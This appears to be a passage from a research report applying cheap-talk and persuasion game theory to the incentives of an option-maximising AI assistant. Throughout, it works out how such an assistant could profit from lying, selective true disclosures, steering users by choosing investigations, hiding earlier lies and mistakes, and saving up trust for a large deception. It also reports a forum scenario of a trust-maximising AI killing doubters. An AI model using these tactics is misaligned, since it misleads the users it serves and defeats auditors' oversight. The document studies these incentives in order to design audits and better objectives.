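*Cheap talk* means statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed speaker who talks to a listener, whose action then affects them both. In the standard example, the fact is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants their action a to equal ω, and the speaker wants it to equal ω + b:

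Listener's loss = (a − ω)²

Speaker's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The speaker's *bias* is b, and both sides know it. For an option-based assistant, the bias is the gap between the outcome the user wants and the outcome that leaves the user the most options. Suppose a user asks what share of their savings to keep in reserve this year, and the share that suits their plans is ω. Unspent money can still pay for almost anything, so the assistant would like them to keep a little more than ω, with b equal to 1/20.

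The assistant can credibly say which of a few intervals the right share lies in, but not the exact share. If the user believed every exact figure, the assistant would always name one that was 1/20 too high, and a user who knew this would stop taking the figures at face value. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the intervals. A user who knows only the interval keeps its midpoint. When the right share, ω, lies on the boundary between two intervals, the assistant must be indifferent between naming the lower one and the upper one. Its favourite action, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the intervals had equal lengths, the boundary would be halfway. To move the halfway point up by b, the upper midpoint has to move up by 2b, so the top of the upper interval has to move up by 4b, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

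The lengths of k such intervals must add up to 1, which gives

Length of the first interval = (1 − 2b·k·(k − 1)) / k

This is positive only if b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)). With a bias of 1/20, three intervals are possible but four are not, since four would need a bias below 1/24. The three lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts are at 2/15 and 7/15. The assistant can say "keep a little", "keep a moderate amount" or "keep a lot", and the user keeps about 7%, 30% or 73%. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two intervals are impossible and the assistant can't convey anything. (The original proof that such intervals exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected. The theorem stands.)

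In this equilibrium, the assistant withholds detail but does not misinform the user. Its three rough messages reduce the user's average squared error from 0.083 with no advice to 0.016.

The same assistant can have a different bias on each topic. It has no bias about the commuter's platform, because she can do more if she knows the right one, so it can tell her exactly which one it is. But it wants the workshop's owner to keep the workshop whatever the planning rules are. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when a speaker's preferences don't depend on the facts, the speaker is indifferent, in every equilibrium, between all the messages it ever sends. If "the rules forbid a sale" made the owner more likely to keep the workshop, the assistant would say it every time. An owner who understood this would ignore the claim, so the lie would gain the assistant nothing.

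So the assistant gains a lot from that lie only if the owner doesn't know what the assistant's score rewards. Few users know this, and in the model, the listener is also assumed to reason without error.

Language models seem to reveal more than the theory predicts, as people in laboratory versions of the game also tend to do. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the speaker and told each one the true number ω, its bias b and the rule for its payoff. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias instead of a vague interval. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of ω + b. With a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Instructing the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

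A listener who has seen enough past messages can subtract a constant exaggeration, but a new user who believed the stated number would do exactly what the speaker wanted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the models against a statistical listener of the first kind. With that listener, vagueness would have lowered the models' payoff overall, so the experiment can't show what they would do where vagueness raises it. The experiment also only described the payoff to the models in a prompt, which is different from training them on it. Still, an auditor who looks only for evasive answers could miss precise ones that are all slightly wrong in the same direction.

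### What the assistant loses when a user catches it lying

Now suppose the user comes back every day. Let T be what the assistant's score gains in each conversation from being believed, and let G be the extra gain from one lie. The user detects the lie before the next conversation with probability d, and then never believes the assistant again. With a discount factor of δ, permanent loss of trust costs

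δT + δ²T + δ³T + … = T · δ / (1 − δ)

The assistant scores at least as high by being honest if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

G ≤ d · δ / (1 − δ) · T

The same condition would apply to an assistant that planned to lie in every conversation until the user caught it, because both the gains and the risks recur.

For example, the exaggeration about the two phone lines gained 0.16 bits. If being believed is worth 0.1 bits per conversation and δ = 0.9, then δ/(1 − δ) is 9, and the chance of detection must be at least 0.16/0.9, or about 18%, to deter the lie. With δ = 0.99, the fraction is 99 and a chance of about 1.6% is enough. If δ is below about 0.62, the assistant still gains by lying even if the user is certain to detect it.

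The discount factor has to include the chance that the user returns. An assistant that barely discounts the future still loses little by misleading someone who uses it once to book a holiday.

The table shows how the required chance of detection changes when one assumption changes at a time. G is 0.16 bits except in the last row, and T is 0.1 bits throughout.

| Situation | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
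| A detected lie ends trust for good | 18% | 1.6% |
| The user returns after only 90% of conversations | 38% | 20% |
| The lie comes to light ten conversations later | 51% | 1.8% |
| The user wrongly accuses an honest assistant 1% of the time | 20% | 4.2% |
| The user trusts the assistant again after five conversations | 43% | 33% |
| The user trusts the assistant again after one conversation | The lie always pays | The lie always pays |
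| The lie gains 4.6 bits | The lie always pays | 46% |

The row on false accusations covers cases where users lose trust in an honest assistant by mistake. Honesty then no longer guarantees a long relationship, so the assistant has less to lose by misleading the user.

The condition adds up bits over time, but Heitzig and Potham's long-term score L adds up penalties, so an auditor applying the condition to L would have to measure G and T as changes in those penalties. The condition also shows only which statement scores higher, and an assistant that uses soft maximisation will sometimes choose the lower-scoring one. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the user detects half of all lies. Honesty then scores 0.29 bits higher. If that is also the difference in Q, an assistant with a choice parameter of 5 will still choose the lie 27% of the time.

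The threat of losing the user's trust deters lying well when the assistant's bias is small. In the savings example, lying gains the assistant at most b², or 0.0025 in squared error. If the user catches a lie and ignores the assistant from then on, the assistant loses 0.083 per conversation. With δ = 0.9, a 0.3% chance of detection is then enough to keep it honest. If the user still relies on the assistant for the rough interval after catching a lie, the assistant loses only 0.016 per conversation, and the required chance rises to 1.7%.

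### Lies that the threat doesn't deter

Some lies are very hard to detect. A user told that the repairs line works 95% of the time, when it really works 80% of the time, learns little from one failed call. Suppose they call the line ten times and conclude that the assistant lied if three or more calls fail. They will catch the exaggeration 32% of the time. If the line really does work 95% of the time, they will wrongly accuse the assistant about 1% of the time.

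Lies that an option is unavailable are often even harder to detect, because they stop the user from collecting the evidence that would expose them. For example, someone who believes an archive is locked doesn't try the door. Option-based scores can reward this kind of lie, so auditors shouldn't assume that a detection rate measured on other statements applies to it.

A prediction that comes true gives users even less evidence of misinforming. When the assistant tells Ruth and Omar that each will join the greenhouse build, both join, see the prediction confirmed, and may trust the assistant more afterwards. But in the water tank case, mismatched pump settings expose the lie in 9.5% of seasons. The lie gains 2.83 bits of aggregate power a season, so with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the gardeners' trust would have to be worth at least 3.3 bits a season to deter it. With δ = 0.99, 0.3 bits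 would be enough.

If both sides know which conversation will be the last, the threat of losing the user's trust can fail to deter lying in any of them. The assistant has no trust to protect in the last conversation, so it lies whenever lying increases its reward. A user who foresees this won't believe it. The assistant then has nothing to lose by lying in the conversation before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier conversation, back to the first. This argument requires a known end and a user who is sure of the assistant's motives. A planned retirement date for a model could make the end known. An uncertain end only lowers δ.

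Users may also forgive an assistant that has lied to them. In theory, believing someone until they lie and never again can sustain full honesty. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that people would carry out this strategy. They compare it to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again. Ignoring the child hurts them both, so both would rather reconcile. A user is in the same position if an assistant is their only source of some information.

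Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore looked for arrangements that the two sides wouldn't want to renegotiate in this way. They proved that no such arrangement gives the listener close to the best outcome they could get if the threat were believable. In the arrangement that is best for the listener, the speaker can tell the whole truth, but the listener doesn't use it entirely for their own benefit. In the savings example, the assistant would tell the user the exact share that suits them, and the user would keep slightly more than that as a concession to what the assistant wants. After a lie, the user would go on listening but act for a while in ways the assistant likes less. The larger the bias, the worse the listener does, although they always do better than with no advice.

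This setting is rather favorable to detection. The speaker and listener face a new problem each round, and in the simplest version each can see the other's whole strategy when the round ends. The main result still holds if they see only the facts, the message and the action. But even then the listener learns the truth after every round, unlike the owner who never checks the planning rules.

### Trust saved up for a large lie

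The gain from lying varies between conversations, so a good record on small matters doesn't guarantee honesty on a large one. An assistant may tell the truth about phone lines for years because gaining 0.16 bits isn't worth the risk, then lie about selling the workshop, where the lie gains about 4.6 bits. With δ = 0.9 and T = 0.1, all the user's future trust is worth only 0.9 bits, so even certain detection wouldn't deter the lie about the workshop.

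In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers a listener who doesn't know the speaker's motives. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even one whose interests conflict with the listener's has a reason to be reliable for a time. This can make a long relationship work without a binding contract. Sobel also describes when the speaker benefits from using that reputation to mislead the listener.

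A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest assistant would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the assistant is always honest. If a dishonest assistant would tell the truth 80% of the time, ten true statements in a row raise this to about 90%. If a dishonest assistant would have told the truth all ten times, because nothing worth lying about came up, the figure stays at 50%. Starting with unimportant questions limits what the user can lose early on and exposes an assistant that lies right away, but it doesn't expose one that waits until more is at stake.

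Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) give a more encouraging result for a speaker who announces what it will do and may then break its word. Each time the listener thinks there is a substantial chance that the speaker will break its word and it doesn't, the listener becomes more confident that the speaker is the honest type. This can happen only a limited number of times, because that confidence can't exceed 100%. Suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the assistant is honest, and each time thinks there is at least a 20% chance that it will break its word. Every kept promise multiplies the 10% by at least 1.25. After ten kept promises it is at least 93%, and an eleventh would take it above 100%. So by the eleventh promise the user must think the chance of a broken promise is below 20%, though the user may still be wrong about the assistant.

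A dishonest speaker can exploit this confidence. In the model of Pei (2023), speakers differ in how much they dislike lying, and listeners can't observe the difference. A speaker prefers to imitate those who dislike lying more, because being taken for one of them brings more trust. All speakers except the most honest type can gain from the listener's uncertainty. If most assistants on the market are honest, a new one with a bad incentive may therefore start with a lot of trust it hasn't earned.

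A concern for reputation can also make an honest speaker less informative. Kivinen and Kuzmics mention a 2001 model by Morris in which a speaker doesn't want to appear biased and so can't reveal everything it knows. An assistant could face this problem if planning rules really did forbid the sale of the workshop. A biased assistant would also say that the sale was forbidden, so telling the owner the truth might make the owner trust the assistant less.

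### Trust as a source of options

In many cheap-talk models, the speaker values trust as a means of getting its own way. An option-based assistant also values it because good advice expands what a user can do only if the user believes it. Take the user in the hall who wrongly thinks the archive is locked. The assistant says it's open, and the user believes this with probability c. Their capability for the archive is then c, and with ζ = 2 their individual power is

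I = log₂(1 + c²)

A user has 0.32 bits if they are 50% likely to believe the assistant, and 0.86 bits if they are 90% likely to. Raising trust from 50% to 90% therefore adds 0.53 bits whenever the assistant has something this useful to say. This gives the assistant a reason to be accurate, explain itself and avoid careless errors.

The same trust makes lies more effective, because a listener who doesn't believe the speaker can't be deceived (Eilat and Neeman, 2023). If the gain from a lie is proportional to c, it becomes 1.8 times as large when c rises from 50% to 90%, while the value of honest advice in the hall becomes 2.7 times as large, so the more trusted assistant has more to lose relative to what it could gain by lying. But people who trust an assistant probably check it less, and if the chance of detection falls by more than a third, the gain from lying grows by more than the expected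 loss.

Valuing trust also gives the assistant a reason to hide lies it has already told. With δ = 0.99 and T = 0.1, a user's future trust is worth 9.9 bits. If a second lie lowers the chance that the user discovers the first from 10% to 5%, it saves about 0.5 bits, roughly three times what the exaggeration about the phone lines gained. The assistant has a similar reason to hide honest mistakes, since admitting one may reduce the user's trust. An auditor should therefore test both the assistant's statements and what it says when users later ask about them.

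Whether Heitzig and Potham's robot takes the effects of repeated interaction and trust into account depends on its model of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham explicitly don't assume that people anticipate the robot's policy, as listeners do in cheap-talk equilibria, because people can't observe that policy. Their model instead describes how people adapt to the robot behaviour they have observed. This is more realistic for most users, but it means that someone new to the assistant may believe its first lie, even if knowing its objective would give them good reason to doubt it. In this model, a lie that nobody discovers never reduces trust. Emmons and colleagues prove that a user who knows the assistant's policy keeps calibrated beliefs, but this doesn't protect users who don't know the policy.

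If the designers go further and assume that people believe the assistant at a fixed rate whatever it does, the assistant will calculate that lying doesn't reduce their trust. It will then lie whenever G is positive, even if real users would abandon it. The auditor should check that modeled trust falls by a realistic amount after a detected lie and recovers no faster than real people's trust does.

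Users can also tell each other about a lie. If an assistant tells the same lie to 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.1% chance of noticing, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If that person's report makes everyone stop believing the assistant, even δ = 0.9 is enough to deter a lie that gains 0.16 bits per user. This protection is weaker when the assistant tells each user something different, because a user who finds one false statement has no direct evidence about what the assistant told anyone else.

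### Rewarding trust directly

One proposal on an AI safety forum is to give an AI the sole objective of maximising the total trust that human adults have in it over time. Its rationale is that trust takes long to build and one exposed lie can destroy it, so honesty is the more stable strategy over a long period. On this view, people often deceive because they need trust only for a while. A politician needs it until the election, and a scammer for even less time. An AI that valued trust for its own sake would have no later purpose to use it for.

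Rewarding an assistant for trust does address the problem of it building up trust to tell a large lie later. An assistant rewarded for options can benefit from losing a user's trust if the lie produces enough options, whereas one rewarded for trust would only lose by it. However, a trust-maximiser has a stronger reason to hide its mistakes. It could also gain by flattering people or bribing them to give favourable survey answers. The proposal is to combine several measures of trust, including whether people follow the AI's recommendations, but it leaves the definition of trust open.

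Commenters objected that the AI would switch to deception once it could reliably game the measure. One added that people often go on supporting a favourite leader after learning that the leader lied, so discovering a lie may reduce trust less than the proposers assumed. Another worried that an imperfect AI might first win everyone's trust and then keep trust at that level, in the worst case by killing the people who might stop trusting it. The proposers replied that total trust keeps growing only while there are people to trust the AI, but they accepted that the AI could still get stuck in a strategy like this.

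The main objection is that the AI might abandon the honest strategy. The proposers replied that gaming the measure would undermine justified long-term trust, and that an honest strategy rules out such gaming. The second point assumes that the AI stays honest. The first depends on how trust is measured. If the reward counts all trust, trust based on an undiscovered lie scores as much as trust based on the truth. If it counts only justified trust, someone has to check whether the AI deserves it, and the lies that matter most are the ones people fail to detect. The proposers conceded that deception might become the more effective strategy at some point, and suggested adding an explicit requirement to be honest.

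The repeated-interaction condition shows how such a switch could happen without a change in the objective. With δ = 0.99, the assistant in the phone illustration is honest as long as users detect at least 1.6% of its lies. A more capable version with the same objective might hide its lies well enough that users detect only 1%, and exaggerating would then score higher than telling the truth. An audit based on one version's detection rate therefore doesn't apply to the next version.

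## How to judge what verifiable statements and binding commitments prevent

Fear of losing a user's trust does little to keep an assistant honest in a single conversation or about something the user will never find out. Two other protections can work even between strangers. The user can insist on evidence, so the assistant can stay silent but can't lie, or the assistant can bind itself to a rule the user can see. An auditor has to work out which false beliefs these protections prevent.

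### Why silence can give the facts away

The classic argument about evidence comes from two papers on selling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can report or conceal any fact about a product but can't misreport one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller with no competitors and no future dealings with the buyer, and so the strongest reason to mislead. In both models, the seller reveals everything.

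The workshop example, with new invented numbers, shows why. The assistant wants the owner to keep the workshop whatever the facts are, and the owner is more likely to keep it if they expect it to earn more. The assistant has accounts showing whether the workshop will earn £10,000, £20,000 or £60,000 next year. The owner knows the assistant has these accounts and thinks the three figures equally likely. The assistant can show the accounts or withhold them, but it can't forge them.

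1. If the owner read nothing into silence, they would expect the average, £30,000. An assistant with the £60,000 accounts would therefore show them.
2. An owner who realises this knows that silence means £10,000 or £20,000, and expects £15,000. An assistant with the £20,000 accounts now does better by showing them too.
3. Silence can then only mean £10,000, so the owner learns the figure in every case.

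Economists call this *unravelling*, and vague statements don't stop it. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more.

Milgrom's proof is shorter. The assistant can always show the accounts, so it will never accept an estimate below the true figure. A rational owner's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

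Asking for evidence also exposes the lie that planning rules forbid a sale, because the assistant has no such rule to show the owner. In Grossman's analysis, buyers treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. They need the guarantee because they check after the sale, when they can still return a diamond that weighs less than the seller promised. An owner can't return bad advice, so either the owner must check it before deciding or the assistant's provider must pay compensation.

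### When silence doesn't give the facts away

The argument depends on the owner knowing that the assistant has the accounts, knowing which way the assistant is biased, assuming the worst if it stays silent, and being able to check the evidence without spending time or money. It is not safe to assume any of this about the users of an AI assistant.

Users often don't know what evidence an assistant has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Suppose the owner thinks there is only a 50% chance that the assistant has the accounts. Out of six such cases, it has no accounts in three, where the workshop earns £30,000 on average,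 and has each of the three sets of accounts once. If it shows only the £60,000 accounts, silence covers five cases with average earnings of

(3 × 30,000 + 10,000 + 20,000) / 5 = £24,000

An assistant with the £20,000 accounts therefore does better by withholding them unless the owner thinks it is more than 75% likely to have accounts. Owners' estimates are still right on average, but an owner whose workshop will earn £10,000 expects £24,000.

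The problem can remain even when listeners have some information of their own. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), investors have private information, and the manager still discloses only news that is good enough. Milgrom avoided the problem by assuming that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." For an assistant, the closest equivalent would be a log of every document it opened, as long as the user could tell that the log was complete.

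Users may not be suspicious enough of an assistant's silence, even when they know it has evidence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. This matters for the workshop because most people sell a business only once and never get that feedback.

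Suppose one owner in four takes silence to mean average earnings, and the others assume the lowest. By staying silent about the £10,000 accounts, the assistant raises the owners' average estimate from £10,000 to £15,000. If more than half of owners were this trusting, it would also gain by hiding the £20,000 accounts. An assistant trained on real users' reactions could learn to do this, much as the senders in the experiment anticipated how the receivers would react.

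Checking is often difficult too. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. To explain the contribution, the doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training. The doctor could more easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but that claim is too vague for anyone to verify.

If checking costs something, users won't check every statement. Suppose a check costs £1 and believing a lie costs £20. Checking is then worthwhile only if the user thinks the chance of a lie is above 5%. The user has no reason to check an assistant that lies less often than this, so voluntary checks can make lies rare but can't eliminate them.

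Finally, silence has no obvious worst meaning if the assistant wants the user's estimate to be neither as high nor as low as possible. Suppose a student works hardest when they are unsure of passing an exam, and the assistant wants them to work hard because a pass would open up more options. The student's past marks imply a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of passing, each equally likely. If the assistant stays silent about both the bad and the excellent marks, a student who knows it does this still estimates a 50% chance, as the assistant wants.

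The same happens if the user doesn't know which choice the assistant prefers. An option-based assistant usually prefers that the owner keep the workshop, but it might prefer a sale if keeping the workshop could bankrupt them. If the owner thinks the two preferences are equally likely, the assistant's silence could mean that it is hiding low earnings to prevent a sale or high earnings to encourage one. With the three sets of accounts above, the assistant hides each set half the time, so its silence gives the owner no information and their estimate stays at £30,000.

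### True statements that leave a false impression

An assistant that can state only verifiable facts can still choose which ones to state. Suppose every workshop is either healthy, with nine profitable months out of twelve, or failing, with only four. An owner thinks their workshop is equally likely to be either. The assistant has the accounts, which are those of a failing workshop, and shows the owner genuine figures for three profitable months.

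If these three months had been picked at random, the owner could be about 95% sure that the workshop was healthy, because a healthy workshop would produce three profitable months 38% of the time and a failing one 1.8% of the time. But an assistant that picks the best months can show three profitable ones whether the workshop is healthy or failing, so the owner should still think the chance that it is healthy is 50%. An owner who doesn't realise how the assistant chose the months ends up with a false belief, although every statement was true.

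Milgrom analysed a case in which a salesman has more facts than the buyer can take in. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports as many of the most favourable facts as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one reported. If the three months shown made £500, £700 and £900, the owner would assume that no other month made more than £500. This protects the owner from being too optimistic, but they still don't learn whether the other nine months made a profit.

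The owner can do better by naming the months. If they pick three at random, a failing workshop has only a 1.8% chance of looking this good. To detect selective reporting, an auditor has to compare what the user believes afterwards with what all of the assistant's evidence supports, because checking each statement separately won't reveal it.

### Steering a user with a truthful rule

Suppose the assistant must report everything it finds, and the user knows exactly how it investigates. This rules out lies and selective reporting, but the assistant can still steer the user by choosing what to investigate.

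*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must by law report its full outcome. The judge knows how the investigation works.

The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times out of seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that means all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. Convicting and acquitting are then equally good for the judge, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, knowing that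 only 30 of them are guilty.

The judge's beliefs are right on average. The judge thinks the chance of guilt is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to 30%. But the investigation doesn't improve the judge's verdicts. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 of the 100 cases. With it, the judge is still right in 70, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones.

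The table compares this with two other ways the prosecutor might communicate. The first row applies the theory of cheap talk to the same case, and the second applies the disclosure argument.

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make claims that the judge can't check | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Show or withhold proof that the judge knows they have | 30 | 0 | 100 |
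| Choose an investigation and report the full result | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The commitment helps the prosecutor but not the judge. A judge would ignore a prosecutor who called everyone guilty, but can't ignore an honest report from an investigation that is right often enough. As Kamenica and Gentzkow explain, the prosecutor commits to limiting what they learn and to disclosing all of it.

An assistant could do the same to the workshop's owner. Suppose the owner will keep the workshop if they think it has at least a 50% chance of surviving, and they initially put that chance at 30%. The assistant could choose a financial test that is passed by every workshop that would survive and by three in seven of those that wouldn't, and report the result honestly. The owner would then keep the workshop 60% of the time. Emmons and colleagues' result about calibrated beliefs applies to this owner, but the assistant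 can still steer the owner's decision.

A user who needs stronger evidence is harder to steer. In this example, the highest possible conviction rate is 0.3 divided by the probability of guilt the judge requires. If the judge requires 90%, the prosecutor can get about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about three of them of innocent people. Users can also choose the test themselves.

An auditor can check whether an assistant has a reason to steer like this by plotting its score against the user's belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that full disclosure is best for the sender, here the assistant, if the curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never lies below it. For the workshop, the curve is flat up to 50% and then jumps, so an uninformative "pass" can be worth more to the assistant than the full truth.

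### Commitments about the assistant's own behaviour

The user may also need to know what the assistant will do. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham give an example with two buttons and a robot that can do task A or task B but doesn't know which one the user wants. The robot can do a task straight away, leave the buttons unlabelled, or label them and bind itself to doing whichever task the user selects.

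With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the user's individual power is as follows:

- If the robot simply does A, a user who wants A always gets it and one who wants B never does, so power is log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits.
- If the robot secretly plans to respond to unlabelled buttons, the user has to guess. Each goal has a capability of ½, and power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit.
- If the robot labels the buttons and the user makes no errors, both capabilities are 1 and power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit.

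The robot therefore labels the buttons, unless the user is so error-prone that they would press the right one less than about 71% of the time. The robot gains from labeling because the user can plan around the labels, and it never needs to learn what the user wants. It doesn't matter which button goes with which task, as long as the user knows.

In the 2025 model, users expect the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out, so both unlabelled buttons look useless to them. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, "not for realism". The result is the same in this example if users instead think all the robot's possible actions are equally likely. Labels are worth less if the behaviour model lets users learn what the buttons do by pressing them a few times. A robot that maximises channel capacity has no reason to add labels, because its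 score doesn't depend on what users believe about its behaviour.

A real assistant can do too many things to describe them all. Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping the user's possible goals, with one button for each group. The assistant starts with a few goals chosen at random, finds the best policy for each, and assigns every other goal to the policy that serves it best. It then recalculates the best policy for each group and repeats the process until the groups stop changing. A short label for a policy leaves out most of its details, so a user may still be wrong about what the assistant will do in an unusual case.

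### What the commitment theorem covers

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham state a more general result for a robot that always takes the highest-scoring action and can bind itself at the start to any *pure policy*, a rule that fixes one action for each state. They assume a single, perfectly rational user who thinks that any action the robot hasn't ruled out might happen, and who has no goals about whether the robot makes a commitment. They conclude that the robot's best choice is to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway, and that this is usually strictly better than not committing.

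The reasoning is that the commitment changes only what the user knows about the robot's behavior, not the behavior itself. The user could still act as before, so knowing the robot's policy can't make any goal harder to reach.

This argument doesn't show that the robot should commit to what it would have done anyway rather than to something else, and the buttons are a counterexample. Without labels, the robot's best plan is to do A whatever the user presses. Committing to that plan gives the user 0 bits, while committing to respond to labelled buttons gives them 1 bit.

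The argument also holds only if the score counts present power alone. If it counts later periods too, a better-informed user may make choices that leave them with fewer options. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the workshop's owner has four equally likely goals this year and that keeping the workshop is worth 20 bits in later years. The owner can sell quickly by giving up the lease and having the assistant complete the paperwork. Once the lease is gone, the assistant would complete the paperwork, because otherwise the owner would have even fewer options. But the owner thinks there is only a 10% chance that the assistant would do so, so an owner who wants to sell advertises privately instead, which works 20% of the time.

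No commitment: log₂(3 + 0.2²) + 0.95 × 20 ≈ 20.6

Commitment to complete the paperwork: 2 + 0.75 × 20 = 17

The assistant scores higher by leaving the owner in doubt. With the same parameters as before, long-term power L is also higher without the commitment (−1.68) than with it (−2.21). So a robot with Heitzig and Potham's objective has good reason to explain how it will react when this helps the user now, but it may prefer to stay vague when the explanation would help the user give up later options.

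### Statements about the world and other people

A binding commitment about the assistant's own behaviour can't turn out false, because it removes the actions that would break it. If the assistant commits to doing A when the user presses button 1, it will do A when the button is pressed. But the assistant can say "the archive is locked" whether or not it is true, because saying so doesn't lock or unlock the door.

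The same is true of statements about other people. The assistant can commit to giving Ruth and Omar the same advice about the greenhouse, but it can't commit Omar to joining. If Omar had already signed up, Ruth could ask to see his signature as evidence. But no document can show that Omar will match whatever Ruth does with the water pump unless he also makes a binding commitment.

An assistant could bind itself to rules about what it says, such as never describing a legal restriction without showing the user the text. This would prevent the lie about the planning rules. But the assistant has no reason to choose such a rule if the lie raises its score, and in the first workshop illustration the rule would lower its score by 4.6 bits. The designers would therefore have to impose the rule. They would also have to decide who chooses what the assistant looks up, because an assistant that reports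 everything honestly can still steer the user by choosing what to investigate.

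## How to change the objective so that misinforming does not pay

Designers can change the assistant's score so that lying no longer raises it, whereas rules about what the assistant may say leave its incentive to lie in place. The smallest change adds one term to the score, and the largest makes the score take into account what the user wants.

### A penalty for false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging lies about other people by penalizing the robot for the "Shannon divergence" between people's expectations and its own predictions, though they leave the exact formula open. The penalty would also give the robot a reason to share its predictions. Designers could apply the same idea to beliefs about doors, phone lines and planning rules.

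A standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If something has probability p in the assistant's model and the user gives it probability q, the divergence in bits is

D = p·log₂(p / q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the user agrees with the model and grows as their beliefs differ more. In the phone line example, the two lines work 80% and 40% of the time, but the assistant says 95% and 5%. The divergence is 0.2 bits for the right line and 0.8 for the wrong one, or about 1.0 bit in total. The lie added 0.16 bits of power, so it scores lower than the truth if the designers subtract the divergence multiplied by a weight above 0.16.

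Smaller exaggerations still increase the assistant's reward, however. Suppose the assistant raises one figure and lowers the other by the same small amount x. The gain in power is about 1.6x bits and the divergence is about 7.5x² bits. Making x ten times smaller cuts the gain to a tenth but the penalty to a hundredth, so for any finite weight on the penalty, some exaggeration is small enough to increase the reward. The table lists the reward-maximizing exaggeration for several weights.

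| Weight | What the assistant says about the right and wrong lines | Gain in power (bits) | Gain after the penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% and 29% | 0.117 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 86% and 34% | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 81% and 39% | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 80.1% and 39.9% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The gain is proportional to x because a user who makes random errors chooses slightly better whenever the options look slightly further apart. A penalty proportional to x would work better here. If the penalty is the sum of the differences between the stated and true probabilities, multiplied by any number above 0.81, every exaggeration of this kind scores lower than the truth. But 0.81 is specific to this example, and designers would need a number that works in every situation the assistant might face.

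A flat denial is penalized more than a hedged one. The divergence is infinite if the user becomes certain that something true is false. If the workshop's owner becomes 99% sure that planning rules forbid a sale, the divergence is 6.6 bits. The lie gained 4.6 bits, so a weight above 0.7 removes the incentive. If the owner becomes only 90% sure, the divergence is 3.3 bits, and the weight has to be about 1.4. An assistant with a weight of 1 would therefore score higher by saying that the rules *probably* forbid a sale, if that is enough to deter the owner.

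The penalty can also miss a lie if it covers the wrong belief. In the water tank example, Ruth expects Omar to ration water, and he does, so her expectation matches the assistant's prediction. Her false belief is about what he would do if she opened her pump. The penalty has to cover beliefs about hypothetical cases like this one to affect the lie.

The penalty also rewards agreement with the assistant's model, which may be wrong. Suppose the archive is locked and the user is 99% sure of this, but the assistant's model represents it as open. The divergence is again 6.6 bits, and the assistant can remove it by talking the user out of a true belief. If training produces the wishful thinking that Heitzig and Potham warn of, this penalty would lead the assistant to pass it on to the user.

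Designers also have to decide which beliefs matter. If all of them count equally, the assistant gets as much reward for correcting a user's ideas about medieval history as for telling them which platform their train leaves from. The objective would also reward the full manual more than the summary in Emmons and colleagues' example of the two command flags, although the summary led to slightly better choices.

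### Softer maximisation

Heitzig and Potham's robot already maximises softly, favouring higher-scoring actions without always choosing the best one, but this does little to make it honest. With a choice parameter of 5, the assistant in the phone illustration chooses the exaggeration over the truth 64% of the time. Lowering the parameter to 1 reduces this to 53%, but at any positive value the assistant exaggerates more than half the time, because the exaggeration scores higher.

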